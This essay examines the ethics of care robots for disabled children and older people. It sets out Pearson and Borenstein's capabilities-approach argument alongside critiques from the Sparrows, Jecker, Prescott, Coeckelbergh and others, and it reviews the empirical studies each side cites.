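# Yvette Pearson on care robots and human capabilities, and the case made by critics

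## The capabilities approach, care robots and Pearson's papers

A care robot helps to look after a person by providing physical help, monitoring or company. Yvette Pearson, a philosopher at Old Dominion University in Norfolk, Virginia, and Jason Borenstein, a philosopher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published several papers on the ethics of these robots between 2010 and 2014. They judge a care robot by whether it widens or narrows what the person it looks after is able to do and be. Other possible standards are whether the person is happier with the robot, whether it keeps them fed and safe, or only whether they agreed to it. Pearson and Borenstein take their standard from the capabilities approach, which developed in welfare economics and political philosophy well before anyone applied it to robots.

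### Capability and functioning

The economist Amartya Sen introduced the idea behind the capabilities approach in *Equality of What?*, a lecture he gave at Stanford University in May 1979. He asked what people who value equality should want to equalise, and rejected the usual answers, resources and satisfaction. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, the approach's other founder, retells his best-known example in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003). A wheelchair user needs more resources than a person who walks to get around equally well. How much a resource helps someone depends on her body and her surroundings, so Sen proposed comparing people by what they can do and be.

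(A care robot is a resource in just this sense. A feeding machine does little for someone who cannot work its controls, however good the machine is.)

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished or lying in the grass. A capability is the real opportunity to have that functioning, whether or not the person takes it up. Nussbaum, in *Creating Capabilities* (2011), explains the difference with another of Sen's examples. A starving person and a fasting person are in the same nutritional state, but only the fasting person could choose to eat. An observer who recorded only their nutrition would miss this, the most important difference between them.

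Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, which are a person's trained abilities and states of health, from combined capabilities, which are those abilities plus the conditions that let her use them. Someone who is able to speak her mind but lives under a government that forbids it has the internal capability without the combined one. The distinction also applies to care robots. A machine that fetches objects changes the conditions around a person, while one that helps a child learn to take turns is meant to change the child. Nussbaum also notes that people can lose an internal capability when they have no chance to exercise it, which suggests that a robot could do harm by taking over tasks a person can still do.

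Nussbaum and Sen both hold that governments should secure capabilities and let people choose their functionings. In their view, a policy that makes good health available respects people in a way that a policy of making them live healthily does not. The philosopher Richard Arneson, who also uses the approach, disagrees and has defended pushing people into healthy lives. Nussbaum makes two exceptions that matter for care. The first is that adults may require some functionings of children, as in compulsory schooling, because without them the child will lack the capability later. The second is respect. She imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny, which they can pay back for respectful treatment or keep and be humiliated. She thinks no government should offer that choice.

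### The ten central capabilities

Sen never fixed a list of the capabilities that count. He thinks the public should decide that through democratic discussion. Nussbaum replies that "freedom" without a list is too vague to condemn anything, since the freedom to pollute is also a freedom. Her list has ten entries: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment.

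Half of these come up often in arguments about care robots. Bodily integrity includes moving freely from place to place and being safe from assault, so it applies to both walking aids and rough handling. Emotions covers love, grief and attachment to things and people, as well as emotional development that isn't blighted by fear. Nussbaum adds that supporting this capability means supporting the forms of human association on which such development depends. Play covers laughing, playing and enjoying recreation.

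Affiliation has two parts. The first is being able to live with and toward other people, show concern for them and imagine their situation. The second is having the social basis for self-respect, which means being treated by others as a being of equal worth and not being humiliated. A robot could plausibly help with one part and damage the other. A machine that takes over washing might spare a man the embarrassment of having a stranger wash him, but it might also remove the only person he would have talked to that morning.

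Nussbaum's category of control over one's environment is narrower than its name suggests, covering political participation, property and work. In *The Intervention of Robot Caregivers and the Cultivation of Children's Capability to Play*, Pearson and Borenstein (2011) write that a robot might give a child some control over her environment for the first time. They seem to mean something more everyday, like reaching the ball, which stretches Nussbaum's category, though in a natural way.

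Nussbaum's central claim about justice is that a decent society brings every citizen above a threshold in all ten capabilities. A country cannot make up for a shortage of one with a great deal of another, or with money. This is probably the most demanding part of the theory for care robots. If a robot greatly improves an old woman's mobility but leaves her with too little human company, someone has still failed her, because the gain in mobility does not lift her above the threshold for affiliation.

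If there is only enough money for either the robot or the visitor, Nussbaum would call the choice tragic. She says the right response to such choices is to ask how to arrange things so that nobody faces them again. Her example is the Indian state of Kerala, where poor parents kept their children out of school because they needed the children's wages. The state introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the lost pay, which nearly ended illiteracy.

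Nussbaum admits that the capabilities approach leaves some questions open. Each nation sets its own thresholds through its politics, within limits, and the approach assigns no final weights to the capabilities. Two people could accept the whole list and still disagree about whether a visit every Sunday puts someone above the threshold for affiliation.

She thinks two of the ten capabilities, practical reason and affiliation, should run through all the others. Practical reason is the ability to form a view of the good and plan one's life by it. In her example, which also fits care homes, people who are well nourished but have no say over their own health and food are being looked after as one looks after infants. By that test, a robot that delivers excellent meals on a schedule the resident cannot change does only part of its job.

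The approach also considers human caregivers, paid or unpaid. Nussbaum treats each person as an end and objects to policies that treat the family as one unit. She points out that many women in the United States give up jobs to look after children or elderly relations, and that housework and elder care on top of a job crowd out health, friendship and leisure. A robot that frees a daughter's evenings therefore provides a benefit that the approach recognizes, but the same principle forbids using her mother as a means to that benefit.

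### Adaptive preferences

The main reason not to simply ask people whether they are happy with the robot is that they may have what Sen and Nussbaum call adaptive preferences, wants that people have lowered to fit poor circumstances. Amanda Sharkey's *Robots and Human Dignity* quotes Nussbaum's remark that "people adjust their preferences to what they think they can achieve". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, someone who is seriously ill by any outside measure may say, and believe, that her health is fine.

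Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes a group of women who did not think they were malnourished or that their surroundings were unhealthy, because they had never known anything else. After a government programme reached them, they kept flies off their food, washed more often, and went to the local government to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Their discontent had gone "way up", so the programme would have looked like a failure in a survey of satisfaction.

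Care offers an uncomfortable parallel. *Robots and Human Dignity* opens with an imagined old woman in sheltered housing who has had no human visitor for days. A humanoid robot brings her food and chats about the weather. She strokes her robotic seal and tells it that at least it gives her life some meaning. She may well be sincere, but her contentment is poor evidence that the arrangement is good, since she may be content only because she has stopped expecting anyone to come.

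The danger in this line of thought is that anyone who dislikes what an old person wants can call the preference adaptive and overrule it. Emphasizing capability over functioning gives some protection against this. If the woman is fond of the seal because she lacks visitors, the remedy is to make visitors available and then see what she does. Taking the seal away would only remove another option. Anyone who calls a preference adaptive should also have to show that a missing option shaped it, which takes more evidence than finding the preference sad.

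Happiness still has a place in the capabilities approach, since Nussbaum's list includes being able to have pleasurable experiences, but it cannot serve as the measure of everything else. Robeyns and Byskov (2025), in *The Capability Approach*, reduce the framework to the claims that the freedom to achieve well-being is of primary moral importance and that well-being is a matter of capabilities and functionings.

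### Three kinds of care robot

Amanda Sharkey sorts care robots for older people into assistive, monitoring and companion robots. The capabilities at stake differ from one to the next.

Assistive robots do physical work for the care recipient or the caregiver. My Spoon, made by the Japanese company Secom, lets people with limited control of their hands feed themselves. Monitoring robots observe people and pass on information. Gecko Systems' CareBot follows an older person around the home, brings medicine, gives spoken reminders at set times and provides a video link for someone elsewhere. Companion robots are mainly for company or play. The standard example is Paro, a robotic seal that is pleasant to touch. According to Sharkey, its sensors detect stroking, hitting, holding and sound, and it responds by moving its tail and body, blinking and making seal noises.

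These kinds of robot overlap. The CareBot hands out medicine, which is assistance, and some monitoring robots also entertain. It still helps to distinguish the kinds, because an argument against one may not apply to another. For example, the objection that people may mistake a robot for a friend probably doesn't apply to My Spoon.

Pearson and Borenstein use looser terms. Their "robot caregivers" include Paro and the robotic dog AIBO as well as machines that lift objects and give out medication. In their paper on robots' appearance, "companion" also covers assistive devices and toys. In 2011 they reported, following the philosopher Shannon Vallor, that most such robots were still in development and were typically used only with small groups under experimental conditions.

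### Pearson, Borenstein and the joint papers

Pearson received her doctorate in philosophy from the University of Miami in 2002, according to Old Dominion University's page on her, and is now a vice provost at Old Dominion. (The engineer who publishes as Yvette Pearson is a different person.) Her early work was in bioethics. The directory PhilPeople lists her dissertation, *Procreation and Obligation*, in which she disputes the idea of an independent right to reproduce, and a 2006 commentary on informed consent that drew on the capability approach four years before her first robot paper. Jason Borenstein also holds a Miami doctorate in philosophy, and Georgia Tech's page on him lists engineering ethics, robot ethics and research ethics among his specialities.

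They wrote five pieces on care robots together in this period:

- *Robot Caregivers: Harbingers of Expanded Freedom for All?*, in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2010, proposes the capabilities approach as a guide to both the design and the use of care robots.
- *Robot Caregivers: Ethical Issues Across the Human Lifespan* is a chapter in the MIT Press collection *Robot Ethics*. Georgia Tech dates it 2011 and Old Dominion 2012.
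- The paper on children's capability to play went online in September 2011 and into print in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2013. It deals with children who have cognitive or physical impairments.
- *Companion Robots and the Emotional Development of Children* came out in *Law, Innovation and Technology* in December 2013.
- *Creating "Companions" for Children*, online in 2012 and in print in *AI & Society* in 2014, asks whether designers should make robots look or act human, and whether they should give them a gender.

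According to a note in the play paper, the two made "roughly equal contributions", and there is no evidence of a different split for the others, so the arguments belong to both of them. After these five pieces, they also wrote a 2016 chapter together on how robots affect contact between people in ageing populations.

Pearson and Borenstein's critics work in different fields, and some published before they did. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow wrote *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), about robots in aged care. The computer scientists Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey have written about robots for older people and, in *The Crying Shame of Robot Nannies* (2010), about robots that look after children. Sherry Turkle, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent years watching children and older people with companion robots and reported on it in *Alone Together*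 (2011), which Pearson and Borenstein draw on repeatedly.

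## Pearson's argument: judge a robot by what it lets people do and be

Pearson and Borenstein don't number the steps of their argument in the play paper, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Care should do more than keep a child fed, clean and medicated. It should secure her central capabilities, including play.
2. An impairment can put some of these out of her reach, and the caregivers who might make up the difference are often exhausted.
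3. A well-designed robot could give the child more to choose from, and give the caregiver back some time and energy.
4. People should therefore design robots, and decide when to use them, by looking at what happens to the capabilities of both.

Pearson and Borenstein conclude only that a robot could be one more way to help such a child, not that it is the best way.

### Play and tired caregivers

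Pearson and Borenstein start with play, which they think is valuable for its own sake and also leads to other capabilities. A child who plays chooses between options and sees how her choice turns out, at little risk, and she learns about waiting and taking turns. They draw on Nussbaum's observation that play doesn't come to children automatically. In some cultures girls get no chance to play and may never learn how. The same could happen to a severely impaired child who spends her days in treatment, if the adults around her come to see her mainly as a patient.

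The two reasons don't apply equally to a child who will not live to grow up. Pearson and Borenstein say that teaching her to manage money makes little sense, and much of the developmental case for play fails for the same reason. They still want her to play, because they think play belongs to a good life however short it is. Their argument is weaker when they suggest that play might compensate people who can't take part in politics or productive work for the approval that others get. Nussbaum rules out that kind of trade-off. If society is what shuts these people out, it still owes them a remedy, even if they have good opportunities to play.

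Pearson and Borenstein cite a 2006 study by Murphy and colleagues in which nearly all the caregivers of disabled children reported harm to their own physical or mental health. Caregivers often neglect their own medical problems for lack of time. A parent who has spent the day lifting, feeding and giving medicines may be too tired to play. If a robot took over some of that work, parent and child could play together, and for some parents this would be the only play they get. Pearson and Borenstein add that a child under constant care has no time alone and may absorb her caregiver's stress, though they concede that nobody fully understands how a caregiver's poor health affects the child.

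Robots may not save caregivers time. Kronreif (2009), in *Robot Systems for Play in Education and Therapy of Disabled Children*, describes a long trial of a toy robot at a school and two therapy institutions in Austria. The robot let children play more independently, but fitting it into the therapy plan made extra work for already overworked teachers and therapists, who used it a little less than expected. A machine that lifts or feeds people might save more time, because it does work that a caregiver would otherwise do by hand.

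Saving caregivers time may also have drawbacks. Vallor (2011), in *Carebots and caregivers*, argues that caregivers gain moral goods from caring for someone, and that robots could take these away in some settings and help sustain them in others. Drawing on her work, Pearson and Borenstein worry that people who never give care may not develop empathy, and that their capabilities for affiliation, emotion and practical reason may suffer. A test based partly on the caregiver's capabilities has to include this possible loss as well as the time saved.

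Pearson and Borenstein presume that human caregivers will still be present for a significant part of the time. Caregivers can then notice if the robot upsets the child, and they may learn about her by watching her play. Designers could make the robot ignore a child who keeps kicking it, reprimand her or stop the game. Pearson and Borenstein would allow a mild response such as a pause in play, but they want a caregiver nearby to decide what to do.

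This condition reduces the benefit, because a father who has to stay nearby while the robot plays with his daughter doesn't get much rest. The argument works best when the robot does the chores while the father plays with her.

### The ball out of reach

In the paper's most useful example, a child with a physical impairment is playing, and her ball is just out of reach. A robot could fetch it as soon as she gives the command, or the adults could let her find a way to get it herself. Pearson and Borenstein compare the risk of too much help to "vulnerable child syndrome", in which parents protect a child so closely that they hold her back. Because some frustration is a normal part of growing up, Pearson and Borenstein want to keep it from becoming excessive without removing it entirely, and to help her handle difficulty constructively.

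That leaves open when the robot should fetch the ball. Their own standard suggests asking what the child would gain by getting it herself. If she can't move toward the ball, leaving it there teaches her nothing. Fetching it puts her back in the game, and if she directs the robot, she also exercises some control. If she could get the ball by stretching, crawling or asking her brother, a robot that always fetched it would take away the practice that makes her better at those things, and after some months she might be less able to do them.

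It also depends on the game. A child who is throwing the ball to friends needs it back before they wander off, and the capability at stake is playing with them. So the same robot action can expand one child's capabilities and limit another's.

*Robot skills and cognitive performance of preschool children* (Poletz, Encarnação and colleagues, 2010) describes an early experiment in which Al Cook and colleagues let nine children under 38 months old, some of them disabled, use a switch-operated robot to bring an object closer. The children pressed the switch when the object was out of reach and left it alone when they could get the object themselves. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a child who controls the switch won't necessarily let the robot do everything.

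### Three studies behind the example

Pearson and Borenstein cite three studies to argue for leaving children room to act. All three support this argument less directly than their paper implies.

Pearson and Borenstein report that Prazak, Kronreif and colleagues (2004) noted that children became too passive in play if a robot did too much for them. The machine was an earlier version of the Austrian toy robot. It picks up Lego bricks and sets them down where the child directs it with whatever switch she can work. The first trials involved three non-disabled children aged five to seven and three disabled children aged nine to eleven, and Kronreif says the team used no quantitative measures.

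The team explained passivity differently the following year. In *Robot Assisted Playing for Severe Physically Handicapped Children*, Kronreif, Prazak and colleagues (2005) call disabled children "passive players" because someone else always has to play for them while they watch or give orders. People had been doing too much for these children, and the robot was meant to remedy that. One eleven-year-old boy, who at home told his father what to do with the bricks, waited for his little sister before he started with the robot. The team guessed that he was used to watching her.

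The worry about robots remains, and the team raise it themselves. Some children with several impairments found the system hard to understand. One solution was to let them choose a brick and have the robot place it in a preset position, which would be easier but would leave less of the play to the child. The team ask how much automation would be useful, the same question as in the ball example.

A nine-year-old girl in the same trials could move only her head. She played for more than an hour and said afterwards that she had enjoyed it because, for the first time, she could play without needing another person. Pearson and Borenstein cite her when they worry that children might come to prefer robots to human contact. That seems the wrong lesson. She had always depended on someone else to play and now had a choice, so by their own standard her case is probably the best evidence in the paper.

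Their evidence about control comes from adults. In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues tested a robotic arm for three weeks with ten people who had spinal cord injuries. They randomly assigned each person to one of two modes. In the automatic mode, the user clicked on an object on a screen and the arm fetched it. In the manual mode, the user directed every movement and turn of the gripper.

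The automatic group finished faster and with fewer commands. Everyone then rated the arm's effect on their lives from −3 to +3. The manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00, and Kim and colleagues concluded that users perceived the manual mode as better. But each person used only one mode, so none could compare the two. The gap is also small compared with the spread of scores in the automatic group, and Kim and colleagues report no significance test for it. The automatic group scored higher on the part of the scale that measures self-esteem.

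They also found that satisfaction in the automatic group was much lower among users who had to give more commands, while in the manual group it hardly varied with performance. People seem to forgive their own mistakes more readily than a machine's. In exit interviews, users said they liked being in charge, though they thought automation could benefit them. These findings give some support to Pearson and Borenstein's proposal that users should be able to switch between modes. They don't show that manual control helps a child develop, since all the participants were adults.

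Pearson and Borenstein cite a study by Poletz and colleagues for the finding that teachers underestimated children until they saw them use robots. They say that people had thought the children in the study "untestable" because of their impairments, but all eighteen were typically developing children aged three to five. The children used switches to drive a Lego truck into stacks of blocks, in two twenty-minute sessions about a week apart. In the hardest task, turning the truck and then driving it forward, the three-year-olds knocked over the correct stack in 4 of 61 attempts and the five-year-olds in 39 of 43. Poletz and colleagues wanted a baseline for normal development so that they could later use such tasks to estimate what disabled children understand.

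The remark about teachers refers to earlier work, in which children aged six to fourteen with severe cerebral palsy used a robotic arm to uncover a hidden toy. The word "untestable" refers to another study, in which ten disabled children played freely with robots. So the finding still holds, though it is reported secondhand, and it matters to the argument because adults who underestimate a child will offer her too little. Pearson and Borenstein's own paper shows how easily this happens. They give severe cerebral palsy, the condition of the children who used the arm, as an example of a mental impairment that could keep a child from learning to read even with good schools.

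They are more cautious about the research in general. They warn that many of the studies took place in controlled settings and may not show how children and robots will get on over months and years. Roboticists also ran many of the studies and may be too enthusiastic about the technology. The longer Austrian trial eases the first worry a little. After six months at one institution, one of seven regular players could play without help and another needed only a few spoken prompts, and across the sites the children did not lose interest. The worry about enthusiasm remains, because Kronreif, who reports these results, coordinated the project.

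### Design or use

Pearson and Borenstein clearly believe that care robots are not inherently dehumanizing, and their position could also be read as denying that robots are neutral. They deny that robots are bound to make people neglectful, and they think a robot can sometimes help a child understand other people. They give the example of an autistic boy who wanted to play tag with a robot called Bandit. When it didn't go along with him, he said, "Now I know how my teachers feel." This stunned the observers, who had assumed he was unaware of his teachers' frustration. It is only one remark by one child, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that time with a robot must make a child less able to deal with people.

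The second half is less certain. Pearson and Borenstein write that whether robots will interfere with children's ability to bond with people will "depend on human behavior", particularly on how much people use the robots and in what settings. They compare robots to television and video games, where they think the main trouble is a lack of moderation. This comes close to saying that a robot is a neutral tool, good or bad depending on how people use it.

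Most of the paper supports the opposite view, though. A designer decides whether the robot waits for a command, whether the child can take over the controls, and whether it has the large eyes that roboticists use to evoke strong feelings in children. Each of these choices makes some outcomes more likely before a parent decides anything. The pair's paper on humanlike and gendered robots would have little point if design made no moral difference. (They also suggest that such questions may shed light on institutions and habits that people already accept among themselves.) So "not neutral" is a fair inference, as long as it means that design influences the outcome and use determines the rest.

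Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024), in *Social Assistive Robotics*, object that ethicists of care robots focus on the individual user and the robot, and use too narrow an idea of freedom. Part of this criticism does not apply to Pearson and Borenstein, because they also consider the caregiver's capabilities and ask which of a child's limits come from poor institutions. But they say little in their play paper about who should pay for the robots, or who decides that a school will buy one instead of hiring an assistant.

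### Jecker's duty to provide robots

Pearson and Borenstein argue that a robot could help, and Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, argues that society may owe people access to one. In *Sociable Robots for Later Life*, Jecker (2021) describes three kinds of robot for older people, most of them not yet built. A "carebot" helps with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating, a "friendbot" also keeps the person company, and a "sexbot" adds physical intimacy.

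Pearson argues that respecting human dignity requires reasonable efforts to keep everyone's central capabilities at or above a minimum level. Robots could become integral to such efforts, and some older people have no other way to stay at that level. Respecting their dignity may therefore require reasonable efforts to give them access to robots.

Jecker adjusts Nussbaum's list. She redefines control over one's environment as the ability to take part in and regulate one's immediate physical surroundings, the everyday sense that Pearson and Borenstein seemed to need. She redefines affiliation as being able to live "for and in relation to others", and she counts a friendbot as supporting it.

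The argument depends mostly on the claim that some people have no alternative, which is more convincing for some of her cases than for others. Adolfo, who is 94 and frail, lives in a village in southern Italy, where his daughter looked after him until she took a job. The family could hire a migrant caregiver, but Jecker points out that employers often exploit such workers and that their own countries will increasingly need them. Adolfo needs someone or something to lift him and help him wash, and a machine might one day do that well.

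Li Wei, an 81-year-old widower in Hong Kong, is a harder case. His daughter, his main visitor, has come less often since the birth of her second child, who is disabled and needs intensive support. Jecker would give him a friendbot to play cards with him and encourage him to go for walks. If that brings him up to the minimum for affiliation, society has met its obligation to him even if nobody visits. If it doesn't, society may still owe him human company even if he enjoys the robot. Pearson and Borenstein's reasoning about exhausted caregivers suggests spending the money instead on robotic or human help with the daughter's child, so that she has time to visit her father.

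## Robert and Linda Sparrow: lost human contact and the limits of choice

When a robot saves a caregiver an hour, someone decides how to use it. Pearson and Borenstein mostly consider a parent, who might spend the hour playing with her child. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines*, consider the manager of a care home, who would probably use it to employ fewer people. Robert Sparrow is a philosopher at Monash University in Melbourne, and his mother, Linda Sparrow, worked as an independent aged-care consultant. The Sparrows judge robots by how they would affect the quality of care in Australian care homes as they actually were, with the budgets they had.

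### Why the cleaner matters

Sparrow and Sparrow begin by pointing out that the only people a frail old person talks to are often those who wash, dress and feed her, or who clean her room. In institutions, cleaners provide much of the human contact, and for someone living at home the cleaner's company may matter more than the cleaning. They cite Australian figures from 1999 in which older people living alone spent more than 79% of their waking time by themselves, and research that links social contact to less depression and longer life.

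So even a robot vacuum cleaner could leave someone lonelier, which makes the objection much broader than one about companion robots. It also applies to the feeding machine My Spoon, since a person whom a carer helps to eat has company at every meal.

Sparrow and Sparrow expect care home managers to use robots to look after the same residents with fewer staff, whatever the designers intended, because many managers already cut staffing as far as they can. In Australian homes for people with high care needs, staff made up 75–80% of operating costs, and managers had few ways to raise more income. Sparrow and Sparrow find it hard to object to a home using robots to give better care if it keeps its staff.

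They also doubt that robots will save money. Care workers earn so little that a robot would have to be very cheap to compete, and homes might hire migrants instead. If that's right, managers have little reason to replace anyone. This doubt is consistent with the forecast but makes it conditional. If robots ever become cheap enough to be common in care homes, they will also be cheap enough to replace staff.

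Sparrow and Sparrow don't accept that robots would make people more independent. When an old woman asks the cleaner to move her armchair, she exercises a little control over her life, and part of the value of this is that another person takes her wishes seriously. A robot could move the chair, but nobody would have listened to her. She may lose the one person who asked her what she wanted, so her case differs from that of the disabled child in Pearson and Borenstein's paper, who gains a power she never had.

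Sparrow and Sparrow think there are some parts of care that robots cannot provide at all. When a friend is suffering, the right response may be to hold her hand or cry with her, and this means something because the person doing it can also suffer and die. They say that if robots became capable of real affection, there would presumably be nothing wrong with relying on them for it, but they think this is highly unlikely. They also regard robot companionship as a form of deception. They would let robots lift and turn people or carry meal trays, provided that no care home cut its staff hours as a result, but they doubt that many homes would keep to that condition.

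### A vote by older people

Sparrow and Sparrow propose settling the matter with a deliberative poll rather than leaving it to philosophers or roboticists. A representative sample of older people would spend an extended period on the question, hear from roboticists and critics, and then vote. The organisers should offer real alternatives, such as more expensive human care, shorter visits from a human, or a campaign to change what governments spend money on, and must not ask people whether they would prefer a robot to nobody.

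The Sparrows predict that participants in such a poll would reject most of the proposed uses. They admit that older people in one nursing-home trial were enthusiastic about the robot, but suggest that they might have liked it less if the home had simply installed it. By contrast, Prescott (2013) reports in *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes* that 60% of people in a European poll wanted to ban robots from the care of children, older people and disabled people. But the pollsters asked the general public for quick opinions, which a deliberative poll is meant to improve on.

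Pearson and Borenstein have little reason to oppose such a poll. Sen wants public discussion to decide which capabilities count, and a poll would be a reasonable way to find out which of them older people think a robot would threaten.

### The happy residents

The 2006 paper leaves open the reply that better robots might make people perfectly content. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, grants this but argues that something would still be wrong.

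Robert Sparrow imagines a long white building between two factories near his university. Instead of windows, it has large screens showing parks and gardens, though some residents have set theirs to show the view outside. Beds turn people over and lift them out. Wheelchairs drive them to meals and to a machine, part octopus and part car wash, that bathes them. A doctor in an Indian call centre treats them through one robot, and relatives "visit" through another. The building is full of laughter because the residents' robot companions never stop chatting to them. Nobody except the residents has been inside for five years.

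Sparrow allows that these people may be happier than residents of a present-day home with stressed and sometimes rude staff. But he argues that happiness can't be the whole measure of wellbeing, because strapping people to their beds and keeping them blissful on morphine would be terrible care. He also rejects getting what one wants as the measure, since someone might want only to collect bottle tops, and people lower their wants to fit their circumstances. He concludes that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or notices them.

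Two of these goods, recognition and respect, are missing from the building. Recognition consists in social relations that acknowledge a person as a particular, valued member of a community. Respect consists in relations that give her ends the same weight as other people's. For example, an insult is a failure of recognition, and an assault is a failure of respect. Sparrow holds that only people can provide either, because a machine has no inner life and doesn't share human vulnerability. A resident who believes her robot values her is mistaken, and she is worse off even if she never finds out. He says the same of people with severe dementia.

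The comparison with ordinary care homes weakens Robert Sparrow's argument more than he admits. He replies that when human staff fail to give recognition, people generally see this as a moral failing. That is true, but the neglected resident still goes without recognition. If the staff insult her, she may be worse off by his own measure than she would be among robots, which can't hold her in contempt. His argument shows that robot care falls short of good human care, but not that it is worse than the care many people now get.

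### Choosing a robot

Sparrow cites Borenstein and Pearson's 2010 paper for the reply he takes most seriously, that although nobody should have to accept a robot, the loss of recognition and respect should count for much less when someone has consciously chosen one. He agrees that this reply has some merit. Someone might well prefer a robot to a stranger for help with bathing, or accept one so that they can stay in their own home. He calls the prospect of greater autonomy the most plausible argument for care robots, but gives three reasons for thinking it weaker than it seems.

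One point is that recognition is still lost even when a person chooses to give it up, and she may be worse off overall, even after counting the value of having made the choice. How much this matters depends on how much of her care the robot takes over. A woman who showers with a machine's help and then has lunch with her neighbours has given up very little, and we can learn little about her situation from Sparrow's building, where robots do everything.

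His second reason, that people can choose only from what is on offer, is stronger. If governments put their money into robots instead of wages, older people may have to choose between a robot and no help, and most will take the robot and be fairly content with it. Pareto and Coeckelbergh describe the reasoning behind such consent as "Better this rather than nothing". Pearson and Borenstein could accept all of this. They value a robot because it adds to a child's choices, letting her play with the robot, with other people, or with both. A care home that offers only robots has taken choices away, even if its residents signed a consent form.

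Third, Sparrow thinks the designers of these robots have power over users, even when each user freely agrees to have the robot. A robot that helps with daily life reflects many decisions about which activities matter, and engineers, officials and companies make those decisions for isolated old people who had no part in them.

Pareto and Coeckelbergh develop the same worry by treating freedom as the absence of domination. A slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By that standard, a robot that collects data in an old man's home could reduce his freedom by giving his children and doctors more power to interfere, whether or not they use it. They also imagine a care home that makes disabled residents use a dressing robot every day because it suits the timetable. The residents end up dressed, which is a functioning, but they have no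 say in when or whether to use the machine. Both cases are hypothetical, but they show why it isn't enough to ask each user for consent without also asking who set the timetable and who chose the robot.

Sparrow's two papers are in some tension. In 2006 the main test was what fully informed older people would prefer. In 2015 he writes that a person's own view of her interests "doesn't settle the matter". He could say that a poll determines what society should offer, while an individual only picks from what it does offer. But if most people in a well-run poll chose the white building, he would have to give up either the poll as a test or his verdict on the building.

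### The nursing home under Pearson and Borenstein's test

Sparrow remarks in a note that recognition belongs under affiliation on Nussbaum's list, and that respect fits best under control over one's environment. These links make it possible to apply the capabilities test to the nursing home he describes.

The residents do well on bodily health and probably on play. They do less badly on the first part of affiliation, living with and toward others, than the story suggests, since they have each other and can talk to relatives through the telepresence robot. They do very badly on the second part, being treated as someone of equal worth, because their society has put them in a windowless building and sent nobody in for five years. Practical reason varies among the residents, since some steer their own wheelchairs and others go wherever the chair takes them. Nussbaum allows no trade-offs between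 capabilities, so health and entertainment can't make up for the lack of equal treatment, and the place very likely fails the test too.

Pearson and Borenstein would disagree with Sparrow about a resident who had many offers of company and refused them all. On their view, the resident has the capability for affiliation, so nobody has failed him. They say that institutions should relieve loneliness unless, like a hermit, the person has chosen it. Sparrow defines recognition as something people enjoy, so on his account the resident lacks it, though Sparrow leaves open whether having such goods available might be enough.

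The difference is smaller than it looks, for two reasons. Nussbaum's objection to paying people to give up respectful treatment would also apply to a state that paid them to accept robot-only care. And someone with severe dementia can't meaningfully turn down a visitor, so the test for her probably has to be the company she actually gets, much as Nussbaum requires some functionings of children.

### What caregivers lose

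Nobody in the white building gives care, so by Vallor's argument the people who might have given it lose a chance to develop empathy and reciprocity. Sparrow finds this fairly plausible but has reservations about the argument's general form. One worry is that it could treat a dependent person as a means of developing other people's virtues. It would be wrong, for example, to make an old man wait for help so that his son could learn patience.

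Pearson and Borenstein respond to Vallor's point and to the Sparrows' fear that robots will let caregivers detach themselves by arguing that it is "not preordained that robots will encourage humans to be neglectful". People who want to avoid their duties can already use a television. Leaving a child with a robot may sometimes be the responsible choice, for example when the only adult at home is drunk or distraught. They concede that robots could damage some relationships and call this possibility a main reason for their research.

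This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks neglect is certain, and the Sparrows write that robots will "inevitably" replace staff. It does little to answer the argument about money, which doesn't depend on anyone being neglectful. A conscientious manager with a shrinking budget could cut the same hours as a callous one. The answer also misses part of Vallor's objection. A daughter who arranges excellent robot care for her father hasn't neglected him, but she may still have less practice in caring for anyone.

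### Is the forecast too gloomy?

Prescott, a researcher at the Sheffield Centre for Robotics, calls the Sparrows' forecast a slippery slope argument and asks how likely each step is. If every falling tree has a 90% chance of knocking over the next one, on average only ten trees fall, though it might seem that the whole forest will. He says old people would end up isolated only if robots worked without supervision, the remaining staff spent no more time with residents, older people did nothing about it, and governments and care providers considered human contact unimportant. He thinks each of these conditions can fail. For example, older voters are numerous, and staff who no longer clean may have more time to talk.

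These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will build the white building. They are weaker against the 2006 paper's simpler forecast, that homes will buy robots and then cut staff hours. Sparrow and Sparrow say that any reduction in contact would be indefensible when people already have so little. Managers who think contact is important can also cut it because their home is short of money. And older voters haven't prevented the neglect that Prescott himself describes in care today. He suggests moving staff time away from people with advanced dementia, who may benefit less from company, toward those who would appreciate it more. Sparrow would count that as taking recognition from the people least able to complain.

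Coeckelbergh also thinks human caregivers should stay, but he thinks such "doom scenarios" misjudge what future old people will be like. They will have spent their lives online and may demand technology in their care. He adds that technology changes what affiliation is. Cutting someone off from the internet now damages her social life, and taking away her robots could one day do the same. He worries instead about disengagement, both of residents from the people around them and of caregivers too rushed to have a proper conversation.

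He is surely right about the internet, but people mostly use it to reach other people. Someone who has always kept up with friends by phone may be just as unhappy as her grandmother if a machine replaces those friends. It is also risky to let the meaning of affiliation depend on what people are used to. If a generation came to expect only robots for company, nothing might count as missing under a test revised in this way.

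### What happened to staff in Japanese homes

The forecast about staffing is the part of this dispute that researchers can check, and the best evidence so far comes from Japan. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025) followed homes over time and found that employment and staff retention rose where homes adopted robots. The link was strongest for monitoring robots and for care workers on non-regular contracts, which are often temporary or part-time. It also found that staff shifted their effort toward "human touch" tasks, and that homes with robots used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers. These results are close to what Pearson and Borenstein hoped for, and they should ease Vallor's worry somewhat. However, robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls.

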